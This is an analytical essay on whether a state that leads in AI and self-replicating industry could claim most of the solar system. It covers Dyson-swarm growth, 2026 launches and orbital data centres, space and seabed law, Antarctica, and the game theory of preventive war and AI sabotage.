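Estimates of the doubling time vary widely. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 design for a self-replicating probe whose 500-tonne replicator would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. At the other extreme, they describe a one-gram acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns. Their own calculation is for dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

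The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the available energy is used to launch material into space, and the rest is used to process it or is lost. Half of the material can be made into solar collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. On these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

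If a second state started the same 31-year project on its own patch of Mercury four years after the first, it would find the planet almost untouched. But the four-year delay would settle most of the outcome. When the first state finished, the second would have reached only the point where the first had been four years earlier, with most of its digging still to do and no material left.

Armstrong and Sandberg were working out what physics allows. They expected self-replicating machines and AI at some point in "the next few millennia", so their 31-year figure is a poor guide to when any of this might happen. They also treat humanity as a single builder. But they argue that the details matter little once each round of collectors powers the construction of a larger one. Under the same condition, a short head start becomes decisive.

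A swarm on this scale would eventually affect the laggard's existing holdings. If it completely surrounded the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, it would block all the Earth's sunlight. The leader would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap, but it would also have to direct the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth. A swarm that captured 1% of the Sun's output and gave off heat evenly in all directions would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. A leader that could close the gap at will would also have power over the laggard that the six-step argument leaves out. A laggard that foresaw this would have good reason to treat an inner swarm as a threat to its survival long before it dimmed the Earth's sunlight.

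### Could the leader keep what it had claimed?

Davidson's claim about permanence depends on the leader keeping its share against a rival that arrives later with equally good technology. Nobody has fought a war for territory in space, so the arguments on both sides come mostly from physics.

Solar collectors would be easy to break. In the design Armstrong and Sandberg consider most likely, most of each collector is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Objects orbiting the Sun at Mercury's distance move at about 48 km a second, so a one-kilogram lump of metal orbiting in the opposite direction would hit a collector with the energy of about a tonne of TNT. Collectors in regular orbits would also be easy to find and target.

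The leader would have an enormous number of collectors, with no central target, and the machines that built them could build replacements. It would usually have plenty of warning of an attack, because journeys between planets take months and a working rocket engine shows up clearly against cold space. If both sides had equal technology, the side with more collectors would also have more energy for weapons and repairs, 64 times as much after a head start of six doublings. A latecomer that destroyed the collectors would be left with debris instead of a working energy supply.

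On balance, this favours a leader that already holds most of the solar system. It is much less clear that the leader could protect its first few installations. At that stage, the laggard's industry on Earth might still be bigger than anything the leader had in space, and missiles could reach anything in low orbit.

A smaller power with better technology could also defeat a larger one. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a huge advantage in intelligence on Earth might defeat even a Dyson swarm. So the leader's share is safe only if its technology keeps up with its rivals' until technology stops improving. A leader that claimed 90% of the solar system could lose it by falling behind in AI.

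Claims on other stars might be harder to overturn, because the first to arrive could spend years building before an attacker got there. *How to make the future better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system, and refers to another essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, for the consequences of how people divide them. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy reachable at 80% of the speed of light. That assumes each probe carries a 30-gram machine able to build everything else on arrival. If the machine weighs 500 tonnes, the launches take 11,400 years. Either way, an order sent to the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive, and whoever or whatever lives there by then may no longer feel that it belongs to the leader.

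### Launches and orbital data centres in late 2026

If states claimed space in proportion to what they launch, the United States would start with a share of space far larger than its quarter of world output. Rockets carried 3,194 tonnes of payload in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to *Satellite statistics* from Jonathan's Space Pages, a long-running record of launches. The American share was 2,712 tonnes, or 85%. In a partial count for 2026, the American share is again 85% and China's is 10%.

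America's lead in the number of launches is smaller. By 5 December, American rockets had made 163 of the year's 286 orbital launch attempts, and Chinese rockets had made 89. The gap in tonnage comes largely from SpaceX, which launched 85% of all spacecraft in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. Aviation Week reports that about two-thirds of the 14,300 active payloads at the end of that year were Starlink satellites, which SpaceX uses to sell internet access.

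The head-start model can be used to make a rough estimate of this lead in time. The United States is launching about eight times as much mass as China. If both countries sent up self-replicating machines in those proportions on the same day, the American machines would be three doublings ahead. That is equivalent to a head start of three months if the machines double monthly, or three years if they double yearly. But nobody has such machines, and the lead in launches may not last until somebody does. In July China became the second country to recover a booster from an orbital launch, and in August it recovered one from a different rocket. In November SpaceX caught the upper stage of Starship, its largest rocket, for the first time, which brings it closer to reusing the whole vehicle.

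Launch cost is still a serious obstacle. Launching to low orbit on SpaceX's standard rocket, the Falcon 9, costs roughly $4,000 per kilogram at list price. In 2025 Google's researchers estimated that the price would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram before computing in orbit could compete with data centres on Earth.

Computing is still likely to be the first large industry to move to space, because its product can be sent to Earth by radio. Google launched a test satellite on 1 October. It is the size of a refrigerator and carries four of the company's AI chips (Maxwell 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). Google plans to experiment with it for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). In November the company also signed a deal with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, to put data-centre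 satellites into orbit. *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers* (Bonk 2026) describes the deal as part of the same project. Blue Origin's large rocket, New Glenn, has flown once this year, and the launch failed.

SpaceX has much bigger plans. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, allowed it to launch Starmind, a system of up to a million data-centre satellites. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 metres, about as long as a jumbo jet, and their altitude as 500 to 1,002 km. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats* reports that SpaceX must start by November 2033, have a tenth of them up by 2035 and half by November 2038. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives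 November 2040 as the deadline for the whole constellation. Newsweek notes, however, that the FCC does not say whether SpaceX has to launch all million. Chinese state media have announced plans for orbital data centres within five years and an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

Even if each Starmind satellite weighed only one tonne, launching a million of them would take more than 300 years at the world's 2025 rate, so the plan depends on Starship flying very often. At 100 kilowatts each, a million satellites would still use only 100 gigawatts, half a percent of the energy people use on Earth.

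Starmind may be a better guide to whether early arrivals crowd out late ones. It would put about 70 times as many satellites into low orbit as there were active payloads anywhere in space at the end of 2025. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that low orbit is "a shared, finite resource" and that every other country and operator would have to manoeuvre around the system. A Chinese operator that arrived in 2040 would have to plan around a million satellites already there, even though an American licence doesn't make SpaceX the owner of an orbit.

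Factories on Earth will have to build all of these satellites and their replacements, and rockets will have to launch them. The industry can't grow faster than those factories and launch sites, so the toy model's monthly doublings don't apply to it. Making solar panels and machinery from material found in space would change this, but nobody is close to doing it at scale. Five uncrewed Moon landings planned for 2026 have slipped to 2027. In July the Chinese probe Tianwen-2 reached a small asteroid to collect samples. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe, went into orbit around Mercury on 21 November after a journey of eight years, but nobody has yet landed a working machine there.

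## What law and current practice say about unclaimed resources

SpaceX's licence lets it fill an orbit it does not own, and the leader in the six-step argument would probably claim most of the frontier the same way. Davidson writes in the Forethought essay that the leading country could outgrow the others "without breaking any international norms". This is easy to accept for a robot factory on the leader's own soil, but the essay also imagines a country seizing control of the high seas and of the sunlight that misses the Earth. States have signed treaties about the sea and space.

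The law is clearer for the sea than for space, where the rules are older and looser. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) bars every state from claiming sovereignty over the high seas and puts an international authority in charge of the minerals beneath them.

### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

More than 110 states belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, including all nine that have nuclear weapons. Article I leaves every state free to explore and use space. Under Article II, space and everything in it is "not subject to national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, so a government cannot easily avoid the ban by sending a company instead. Any member can leave with a year's notice.

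The treaty does not mention mining, and lawyers disagree about whether someone who mines ice on the Moon may own it. Those who favor ownership often compare mining to fishing, where a crew owns its catch without owning the sea. *Space Resources*, from the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), describes an emerging consensus that extraction is allowed if nobody appropriates the ground. The view also has support outside the United States. *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space* (Su 2022), from Wuhan University, argues that the treaty's ban on appropriation does not extend to exploiting non-living resources. *Star Wars*, from the left-wing British think tank Common Wealth, argues that until recently people understood the treaty to rule out owning the resources as well as the land, since private property needs a state to guarantee it. The European Society of International Law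 (ESIL 2024) describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial among both states and experts.

State practice so far favours ownership. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all brought lunar rock home and kept it, and nobody objected. To set a precedent, NASA offered in 2020 to buy small samples from companies that collected them on the Moon, and one company bid a dollar, according to a news report cited in *Space Mining*.

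The comparison with fishing works much less well at the scale Davidson has in mind. Fishing leaves the sea in place, but a leader that dismantled Mercury to build solar collectors would own everything it had extracted, leaving no planet for Article II to protect. A leader could also exclude others without mining, by filling the best orbits with collectors, which the words "by means of use" seem to cover. So on at least one plausible reading, a leader that took 90% of the solar system would violate the treaty even if it never claimed any territory.

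It would be hard to say when the violation began. Almost everyone would consider the first thousand collectors lawful, and no court has ruled on how many it takes for use to become appropriation.

### National laws, the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

The United States adopted the permissive reading in law in 2015. An American who recovers a resource in space may "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it, and Congress added that the country was not by this asserting sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, when people expected robotic mining to be at least 20 years away, according to the EJIL Blog's *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?* The United Arab Emirates and Japan have since done the same.

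By contrast, the Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to set up a system for sharing the benefits once mining is about to become feasible. It has had only 17 members since Saudi Arabia left at the start of 2024. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Pakistan is the only nuclear-armed member.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States drafted in 2020, have won much more support, with about 60 signatories by early 2026. The Accords are not legally binding, but their signatories agree that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also agree that an operator may announce a safety zone around its work, and that others should coordinate with the operator before doing anything there that might interfere. The zone should be reasonable in size and end when the work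 does. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have signed: the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel. China and Russia have not, and are planning their own lunar base, a project Pakistan has joined.

A United Nations working group is trying to write principles that both camps can accept. In October 2025 its draft included a proposed line that extraction "does not inherently constitute" appropriation, a phrase also used in the Accords. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists this line among the proposals on which delegates had no common understanding. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session* (2025), Mexico welcomes the first draft, while the Dominican Republic insists that states uphold non-appropriation.

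The group's chair, Steven Freeland, told delegates in April 2026 that it aimed to reach consensus by 2027, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Freeland published a consolidated draft in September. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, notes that the draft selects, combines or removes the many alternatives in earlier versions, and suggests that the principles could become the foundations of international law on space resources. Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), of the Russian foreign ministry's university, are less hopeful in *Природоресурсная деятельность в космосе в фокусе ООН*. They find that states' positions are moving further apart, and that the draft may win wide support without settling the main disputes, which include private ownership, quotas, safety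 zones and how to share the benefits. The principles will not be binding, so a leader could accept them and still take most of what it could reach.

### Satellite orbits and radio frequencies

States were claiming orbits long before they began arguing about lunar ice. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, registers which satellites use which radio frequencies in which orbits. Governments file on behalf of their operators, and later filers must coordinate with earlier ones.

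A government can file with the ITU for satellites before it has any rockets. According to Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, an operator has to launch a tenth of its satellites within nine years of filing, half within 12 and all within 14. An operator that misses a deadline keeps some of its rights, because the ITU reduces the filing in line with what is in orbit.

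In practice, the United States moved first. SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in bulk in 2019 and now has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek. In July it asked American regulators for permission to launch another 100,000, as Jewett (2026) reports in *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*. In November it received a licence for Starmind's million data-centre satellites.

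In response, China had applied for 244,000 satellites by June, although it had only 1,300 to 1,900 in orbit. To meet the first deadline in full, it would have to launch 24,400, at least 12 times as many as it has now. TechNews' *申報 24.4 萬顆衛星、在軌僅千餘顆，中國遭批頻譜囤積* (2026), a Taiwanese report, relays accusations that China is hoarding spectrum. Baranda's *China pretende lanzar cerca de 200.000 satélites mientras EE.UU. denuncia comportamientos atípicos* (2026) reports that the United States has complained of atypical behaviour and that experts doubt China can launch so many. The United States weakened its complaint by later licensing a million satellites for one company, SpaceX, although SpaceX has shown that it can launch thousands. Any country can file, and in 2021 Rwanda applied for about 330,000 satellites.

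Filing early may matter less for orbital data centres than it has for other satellites, because the ITU's rules cover radio waves but not lasers. Starmind's satellites would communicate with one another largely by laser, using radio for control and as a supplement. A rival would then have little trouble finding a free frequency, even if the orbits were crowded.

Xinhua's *U.S. grants SpaceX to deploy 1 mln satellites for data centers* (2026) describes objections to Starmind from satellite companies, which petitioned the regulator to refuse the plan, and from the American Astronomical Society, which was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision. The regulator took ten months to approve the plan. Foreign governments have complained about earlier satellites. In 2021 China told the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites. The nearest thing to a threat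 of force came in 2022, when a Russian diplomat warned at the UN that commercial satellites could become "a legitimate target for retaliation". But Russia was objecting to their use in the war in Ukraine and made no demand about the orbits they filled.

States without rockets have sometimes gained more from votes in international bodies than from claims of ownership. In 1976 eight countries on the equator, including Colombia and Indonesia, declared that they owned the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 km up, stays over the same spot on the ground. No major space power accepted the claim. But developing countries kept pressing the issue at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and in 1988 its members agreed to reserve a slot for every country in certain frequency bands. A lagging state could ask for similar reservations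 on the Moon. On 26 November the ITU's members adopted a resolution from China, Russia and Brazil on radio frequencies for lunar exploration, the first of its kind. The Chinese report *我国主导推动ITU通过月球探索决议 频谱治理开启新篇章* (2026) says that ten states have filed for lunar networks and that the resolution gives none of them exclusive use of a band.

### A lunar reactor and the ground around it

No country has yet kept another off any part of the Moon, but the United States is already worried that one will. In the summer of 2025, Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, directed the agency to have a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor ready to launch to the Moon by the end of 2029. China and Russia had announced plans to put a reactor there by the mid-2030s. Duffy warned in the directive that the first country to do so "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" and make it much harder for the United States to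 set up a base.

The United States, which launches most of the world's payload, feared that its rivals would shut it out, so it tried to reach the Moon several years before them. An order that President Trump signed in late 2025 calls for Americans to land there by 2028 and start building a permanent base by 2030, according to the Russian news site Infox.ru's *Трамп опубликовал изображение Луны с подписью «Луна наша»* (2026). China and Russia have not threatened to stop the planned American lunar reactor, and nobody has launched one.

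The Outer Space Treaty doesn't provide for keep-out zones. Article XII requires states to open their lunar bases to visitors from other member states that give notice and allow visits in return. But a reactor could keep others away in practice, because Article IX requires states to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference, and few people would want to approach a running reactor. A safety zone under the Artemis Accords must be temporary, but a reactor could run for ten years, and its owner could then replace it.

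Even a small keep-out zone could give a state control of valuable ground on the Moon. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) puts the Moon's most continuously sunlit ground at about one square kilometre in total. It describes a hypothetical case in which a state places a delicate solar telescope on one of these peaks. Other states would have to stay away to avoid disturbing the telescope, so the state would in effect acquire the peak without claiming it. A keep-out zone with a radius of one kilometre covers about three square kilometres. The peaks are scattered, so a single zone would not cover them all, but a few might cover most of those worth having.

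ESIL's *Space Mining in Practice* discusses a case in which two companies want the same site and dust from one company's work could damage the other's machines. The treaty's principles of free use, due regard and non-interference help, but they do not clearly settle who has priority. A company already on site would have the practical advantage until the dispute was resolved.

A claim to the Moon has so far drawn very little reaction. In September President Trump posted a picture of it with the words "The Moon is ours", which Open Magazine's *From ‘The Moon is ours’ to ‘Hormuz is American territory’* (2026) lists among his wildest claims of the year. The post had no legal effect. Moskva 24's *Песков не увидел в словах Трампа территориальных претензий на Луну* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, saw no territorial claim in it and added that Russia does not support privatisation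 in space. RIA Novosti's *Песков прокомментировал слова Трампа о Луне* (2026) quotes him as saying that Russia could only welcome the work of American astronauts there. Russia probably found it easy to be relaxed about a social media post, and its response to an attempt to fence off part of the Moon would be a better test.

### Seabed mining under American permits

The deep seabed has the strictest rules of these cases, and one country is openly bypassing them. Under the Law of the Sea convention, the minerals beyond national waters are also "the common heritage of mankind", and only the International Seabed Authority can license anyone to mine them. It has issued about 30 exploration contracts but no mining licence, because its members are still negotiating the terms.

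The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 law lets it issue its own mining permits to American companies, while stating that the country claims no sovereignty over the seabed. Congress reused this disclaimer almost word for word in the 2015 space law.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these permits. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, applied within days. Its application now covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between 1% and 2% of this Pacific plain between Hawaii and Mexico, which is scattered with lumps of nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The American ocean agency has since certified the company's application to explore, the first it has certified since Trump returned to office. The Center for Biological Diversity and another group sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had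 kept the relevant studies from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its permit to mine by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next*, 2026). A second company passed an early stage of the process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

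Other states have protested. China's foreign ministry said that Trump's order violated international law. China has a practical reason to defend the Authority, which has given it five exploration contracts, more than any other country. The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, objected to any mining outside its rules, and in July 2025 its council asked for an inquiry into whether its contractors were breaching their obligations. James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, objects that the American route lets companies bypass the UN's protections. About 40 countries want a pause on all deep-sea mining, but nobody has threatened to stop a ship.

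Members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have promised not to recognise seabed mining rights acquired outside the International Seabed Authority. The Metals Company depends on a mining ship from Allseas, a Swiss company, and has had its nodules processed in Japan. Switzerland and Japan are both members, and if they enforced the rule, they could badly delay the project without using force. A leader that could build its own ships and smelters within months could not be delayed this way.

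For comparison, the American government leased out seabed in its own federal waters in November, where other countries have no claim. One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The price suggests that a first-comer may have to pay very little for a resource while nobody knows whether it is worth anything.

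### Excluding others without owning anything

In all of these cases the first mover has disclaimed ownership or not mentioned it. As in the first toy model of space, its use shuts others out only where good sites are scarce. Two reactors cannot stand on the same peak, and two satellites cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interference. But more than 98% of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone lies outside The Metals Company's application, so a latecomer can mine elsewhere. A leader can therefore take the best sites without claiming to own them, but it could take nearly everything this way only if it expanded fast enough to reach the other sites first too.

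Laggards' responses depend on what they can do. China protests about the seabed, where the existing rules suit it, and files counter-claims in orbit, where the rules let it reserve a place cheaply. Smaller countries have mostly aligned themselves with larger ones. Luxembourg copied the American law, India signed the Accords, and the Cook Islands have agreed to work with both China and the United States on the minerals in their own waters. No state has threatened force over an unclaimed resource in any of these cases. That fits the argument's second premise, but the stakes have been tiny so far, since nobody has yet sold a commercial cargo of metal from the international seabed or from space.

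Norms can also change to fit what the first mover does. Blount (2026), in *The Continued Entanglement*, recalls that when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the satellite flew over other countries without their permission, and none objected. This established that satellites may pass over anyone's territory. Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, told President Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", because the Americans wanted to fly spy satellites. The seabed rules also changed to suit the countries that could mine. Industrial countries disliked the mining part of the 1982 convention, which would have obliged companies to share their technology. In 1994 the convention's members dropped that obligation, and most of the industrial countries then joined.

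Davidson is probably right that a leader could avoid breaking norms for most of its expansion, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the leader would help decide what the norms were. Taking nearly all of the solar system would still be hard to reconcile with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, unless other states had got used to such expansion by then.

### Antarctica and the rules that have lasted

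Antarctica is the best evidence that a treaty can remove the advantage of arriving first, which the space treaties do not clearly do. Seven countries had claimed parts of it by the 1940s, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, nobody gave up a claim, but nothing a state does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim or create a new one. Members can also inspect one another's bases at any time, and in 1991 they banned all mining. The treaty has lasted for 65 years, through the Cold War and the Falklands War.

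Several things have kept the Antarctic mining ban in force. Mining under ice averaging about two kilometres thick would lose money, so countries give up little by banning it. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised no claims and reserved the right to make their own, so each had reason to fear a scramble that the other might win. Countries that do serious research there also get a vote, which gave latecomers such as China and India a reason to join the system instead of challenging it.

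States were less restrained where they could make money. In the seas around Antarctica, whaling fleets hunted blue whales almost to extinction, although an international commission had set limits since the 1940s. The Soviet Union secretly killed about 180,000 more whales around the world than it reported. China and Russia now repeatedly block new marine reserves in the same Antarctic waters, where both have fishing interests.

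The Outer Space Treaty has also held in important ways. Between 1969 and 1972 the United States was the only country able to land people on the Moon, and it could have claimed as much territory there as it liked. Congress declared that the flag its astronauts planted was "a symbolic gesture of national pride in achievement" and not a claim. The treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has also lasted, although the treaty has no provision for inspecting satellites. Blount explains that such weapons would leave almost no time for defense, so the first country to deploy them would be tempted to strike before its rival caught up, which both superpowers wanted to avoid.

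The superpowers made those bargains when neither knew which would be ahead in ten years and each could seriously harm the other in space. Blount finds that restraint weakened after the Cold War, as the agreements that protected both sides' satellites lapsed. Since 2007 China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed a satellite in a weapons test. An AI leader that expected to stay ahead would have less to gain from mutual restraint than either superpower had in 1967. It might still accept limits if the laggard could wreck its early installations, or if it cared about its reputation with countries whose trade it needed. In Antarctica, cheap and capable mining robots would remove the main reason the mining ban has been easy to keep. From 2048 any state with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty can call a conference to review the ban, though lifting it would need broad agreement.

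## Whether the laggard could stop the expansion by force

If treaties do not hold the leader back, the laggard might try force. Davidson leaves this possibility out of his argument. In the discussion of Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that even a small nation with a long enough head start in AI could easily outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The fifth premise is that the laggard would not attack, or that its attack would fail.

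### Why a declining state might fight first

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be in a worse position later. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why a state might attack for this reason even if it understood its rival perfectly. War is destructive, so there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. A rising state could offer one by promising not to use its future strength to demand more. But no outside authority can enforce that promise, and the rising state will have reason to demand more once it is stronger. The declining state can foresee this and may decide to fight while its chances are still good.

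In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown, even if it expects no attack. That describes the laggard well, because its territory is safe and it objects to a future in which it owns 1% of everything.

Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might gladly have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have made it keep the promise ten years later. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growth caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia. But the fear did make them more willing to risk a war.

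Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that war becomes likely when the shift in power is large and fast. Suppose fighting would destroy a fraction d of whatever the two states are dividing, and the rising state's chance of winning a war will increase by Δ before the next round of bargaining. If both states care enough about the long run, the declining state does better by fighting now when

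Δ > d / (1 − d)

If war would destroy a fifth of the total, the rising state's chance of winning has to increase by more than 25 percentage points, say from 40% to 70%. A leader growing at 5% a year while everyone else grows at 3% needs more than 50 years to go from a quarter of world output to half, so its chance of winning would probably rise too slowly to meet this condition. A leader that doubles its output every year reaches half in less than two years.

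*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's theory to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because states cannot bind themselves to keep agreements. It also argues, as Fearon does, that states can nearly always divide what they are fighting over, if only by drawing lots. The frontier should be easy to divide, since it contains a million asteroids.

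The same theory gives a reason to expect no war if the leader expands gradually. Powell describes another of Fearon's results, about states bargaining over sources of power such as territory. If each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker state gives way every time, because each demand leaves it no worse off than fighting would. War becomes possible when a single concession changes the balance abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In space, each new asteroid mine would be a small concession, but giving up control of low orbit might change the balance abruptly.

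### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon notes that a declining state would not need to attack early if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting its rival's new demands. A second-strike capability gives the laggard something close to this commitment, but only for what it already holds. The laggard therefore does not need to attack now to keep its territory later, and its motive for a preventive attack would mostly be to stop the leader from expanding into the frontier.

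Nuclear weapons also make war far more destructive. In Powell's formula, if war would destroy half of what the states are dividing, the rising state's chance of winning would have to increase by more than 100 percentage points to justify war, which is impossible. A full nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of what the leader and the laggard hold on Earth. But if they are also dividing the solar system, everything on Earth is less than a billionth of the total, measured by energy. Even the worst war would then destroy almost none of the total, and a tiny shift in power would justify one. No real government measures its country by energy, but the comparison shows that the result depends heavily on how much the people deciding value the frontier.

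The leader also has existing holdings. Its laboratories, data centres and robot factories are mostly on its own soil, where its nuclear threats are most credible. States have preventively attacked nuclear programmes several times. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, and the Soviet Union hinted at an attack in 1969, after China had the bomb, but neither went ahead.

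### A toy inequality for the laggard's choice

Let H be the value of everything the laggard holds, and F the value of the share of the frontier that it would gain by stopping the leader. Let q be the chance that an attack stops the leader, and r the chance that it brings ruinous retaliation. Attacking then pays only if

qF > rH

If q is 0.5 and r is 0.9, F has to be more than 1.8 times H. The laggard's government would have to value a share of the frontier it has never had at nearly twice as much as its whole country, including the people in it. The numbers in every row of this table are invented to show how the choice changes with the kind of attack.

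| Kind of attack | q | r | F must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike on the leader's industry | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 × H |
| Conventional strike on its data centres | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 × H |
| Nuclear explosion in low orbit | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 × H |
| Covert sabotage | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 × H |

The inequality overstates the case for the nuclear strike, because it counts the frontier as a gain even if retaliation has ruined the laggard. If a ruined state could not use the frontier, and the chances of success and ruin were independent, q would have to be multiplied by 1 − r. F would then have to be more than 18 times H. This correction makes little difference for the attacks with a low r.

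F also depends on how patient the laggard's government is. If the frontier will pay off only in 30 years and the government discounts the future at 5% a year, F would have to be nearly eight times H to justify a nuclear strike, even without the correction. F would be higher if the government expected the leader to use its wealth one day to disarm the laggard. The laggard might then lose H even if it didn't attack, so it would risk less by attacking.

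A country's rulers may value H differently from its population. Powell describes a ruling faction that prefers war because winning would help it stay in power, even though the country would do better with a settlement. A regime that expected to lose power because of its country's relative decline might also gamble on war.

The chance of ruin, r, is lower for small attacks partly because the laggard can also retaliate. A leader that destroyed the laggard's cities in response to a damaged data centre would lose its own cities. In June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to damage Russian strategic bombers at bases as far away as Siberia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The two countries were already at war, so the case is weaker evidence of how a state would react to a sudden attack in peacetime.

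The leader can also change the laggard's choice by offering it something. Suppose it promises the laggard a share of the frontier worth S, which the laggard would forfeit by attacking, and the laggard thinks the leader will keep its word with probability c. Attacking then pays only if

qF > rH + cS

Suppose H is 100, F is 300, q is 0.5 and r is 0.9. If the leader promises nothing, attacking brings the laggard an expected gain of 150 and an expected loss of 90. A promise the laggard fully believed would have to be worth 60, a fifth of F, to offset the difference. If the laggard thought there was only an even chance that the leader would keep its word, the promise would have to be worth 120.

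Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that preventive war is more likely when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Davidson has in mind a promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, but a laggard with a dependable arsenal can already protect most of what that promise covers. The promise would do little to satisfy a government that objected to its share of the expansion.

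*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026), which models the race to AGI, suggests that sharing the prize could help. In the model, promising the loser a large enough share reduces the pressure to go first. The risk of a disaster that would hit both competitors equally does not slow either of them, because holding back would not spare a competitor whose rival went ahead. The laggard's decision to attack differs because it can avoid retaliation by not attacking, so the danger of retaliation still restrains it.

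### Sabotaging the leader's AI

The laggard could sabotage the AI that drives the leader's growth. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the major powers can already do this to one another. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. A state that expected this would have reason not to make such a bid.

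Critics, including several RAND analysts, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Everyone can see a nuclear attack, and the victim retaliates afterwards. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on whatever it can learn about a guarded project. It might strike too late, or strike a project that was far from succeeding. The leader could also spread its computers over many sites, put some underground and keep copies of its models. As Delaney's example of Russian jets suggests, a threat can work without a clear line. But a vague threat is better at making a leader cautious than at making it give up decades of growth.

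MAIM is also less suited to the danger in the six-step argument than to its intended purpose, stopping a state from reaching superintelligence alone. Reaching superintelligence might depend on a few projects over a year or two, but the leader here keeps growing long after it has built AGI. By then, sabotaging a training run would not remove its existing models or the factories they run. The laggard would have to keep destroying chips, power stations and factories, and each attack would look more like war.

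Sabotage can still delay the expansion. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching.

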